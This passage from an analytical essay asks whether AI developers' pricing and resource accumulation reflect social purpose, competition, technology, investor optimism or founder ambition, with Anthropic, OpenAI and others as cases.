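Competition explains these cuts at least as well. Lehr and Restrepo extend the model to several identical firms that compete. By their formula, two profit maximisers with the costs above would charge £12, the same as a monopolist with a social purpose. With three firms, profit maximisers would charge £11.25 and socially minded firms about £10.60. Low prices are therefore weaker evidence of a social purpose in a more competitive market. Charging extra for AI that replaces low-paid workers would still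 be a distinctive sign of one, but there is no sign that any of the six companies does so.

Anthropic charges more than many rivals. On Vercel, a platform that sends requests to many AI models, downloadable models handled more than half the text in August, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Its customers there must have paid, on average, at least about twice as much as other developers' customers for the same amount of text. Some of that premium reflects better models, so it is weak evidence about the company's motives.

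A company can also charge high prices now to fund a purpose it will pursue later. A founder who planned to give away a fortune would charge what a profit maximiser charges and donate the money later, like the spectacle foundation saving for operations. Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, and their stake was worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so the promise covers some $120 billion. Lehr and Restrepo's benchmark applies to companies that pursue their purpose through the prices they charge. It also leaves out AI's non-economic dangers, so it can't be used to judge whether a company that worries about catastrophe should sell less or train more slowly.

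### Other reasons to accumulate

Technology alone might have made these developers gather resources. Larger models trained with more computing power have generally performed better, so a developer would want large models and a lot of computing power even without competitors. OpenAI's leaders reached that conclusion in 2017, when few organisations were trying to build AGI. Competition probably affects how quickly developers gather resources more than whether they do. A developer with rivals four months behind has to buy chips now instead of training a large model over several years, as a lone developer could. DeepSeek's experience suggests that developers trying to lead bear the highest costs. It put the computing cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

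Investors' optimism is a second possible explanation. Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars with nothing to sell, so competition for customers cannot explain its fundraising. Anthropic had spent little of the $141.1 billion it had raised, and held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. That is closer to hoarding than anything the listed foundation-owned companies did, although Anthropic's future bills are much larger than the amount it held. If investors are providing the money because they expect too much, the resources these firms have accumulated reflect that optimism rather than what competition rewards.

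The companies are also financially linked. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as revenue. The International Monetary Fund fears that disappointment would bring falling share prices, bad debts and lost revenue all at once. Sceptics had no simple way to bet against Anthropic itself until November, but they can now sell its shares short. This removes one of the conditions under which optimists can keep winning in Blume and Easley's theory.

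AI developers may be large because their founders are ambitious. People who want to stay small are unlikely to start a company that aims to build AGI, so the developers would be large whatever competition rewarded. Ambition does not explain as well why OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned limits that their own leaders had set. They did so when money was short or rivals were advancing, as the argument from rivalry predicts. But success may also have changed what the leaders wanted, and nobody outside the companies can rule that out.

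The list of cases leaves out developers that disappeared or turned to other work. Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, raised about $1.5 billion, but the money did not keep it competing. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff, including two of its founders. EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers, trained one of the largest openly available language models in 2022, then turned mainly to research on how models work instead of trying to pay for ever larger ones. A survey of today's biggest developers would miss both and so overstate how well accumulation works.

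A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. Anthropic's fundraising shows that a public purpose doesn't always keep capital away, and Ai2's survival shows that a developer doesn't have to grow rich to stay in operation. But these cases can't show how often competition changes a company's purpose, or whether Anthropic would have behaved differently with an ordinary charter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence also grew out of one circle of people who shared a belief in very large models before the companies competed with one another, so similar behaviour by all three is closer to one observation than to three.
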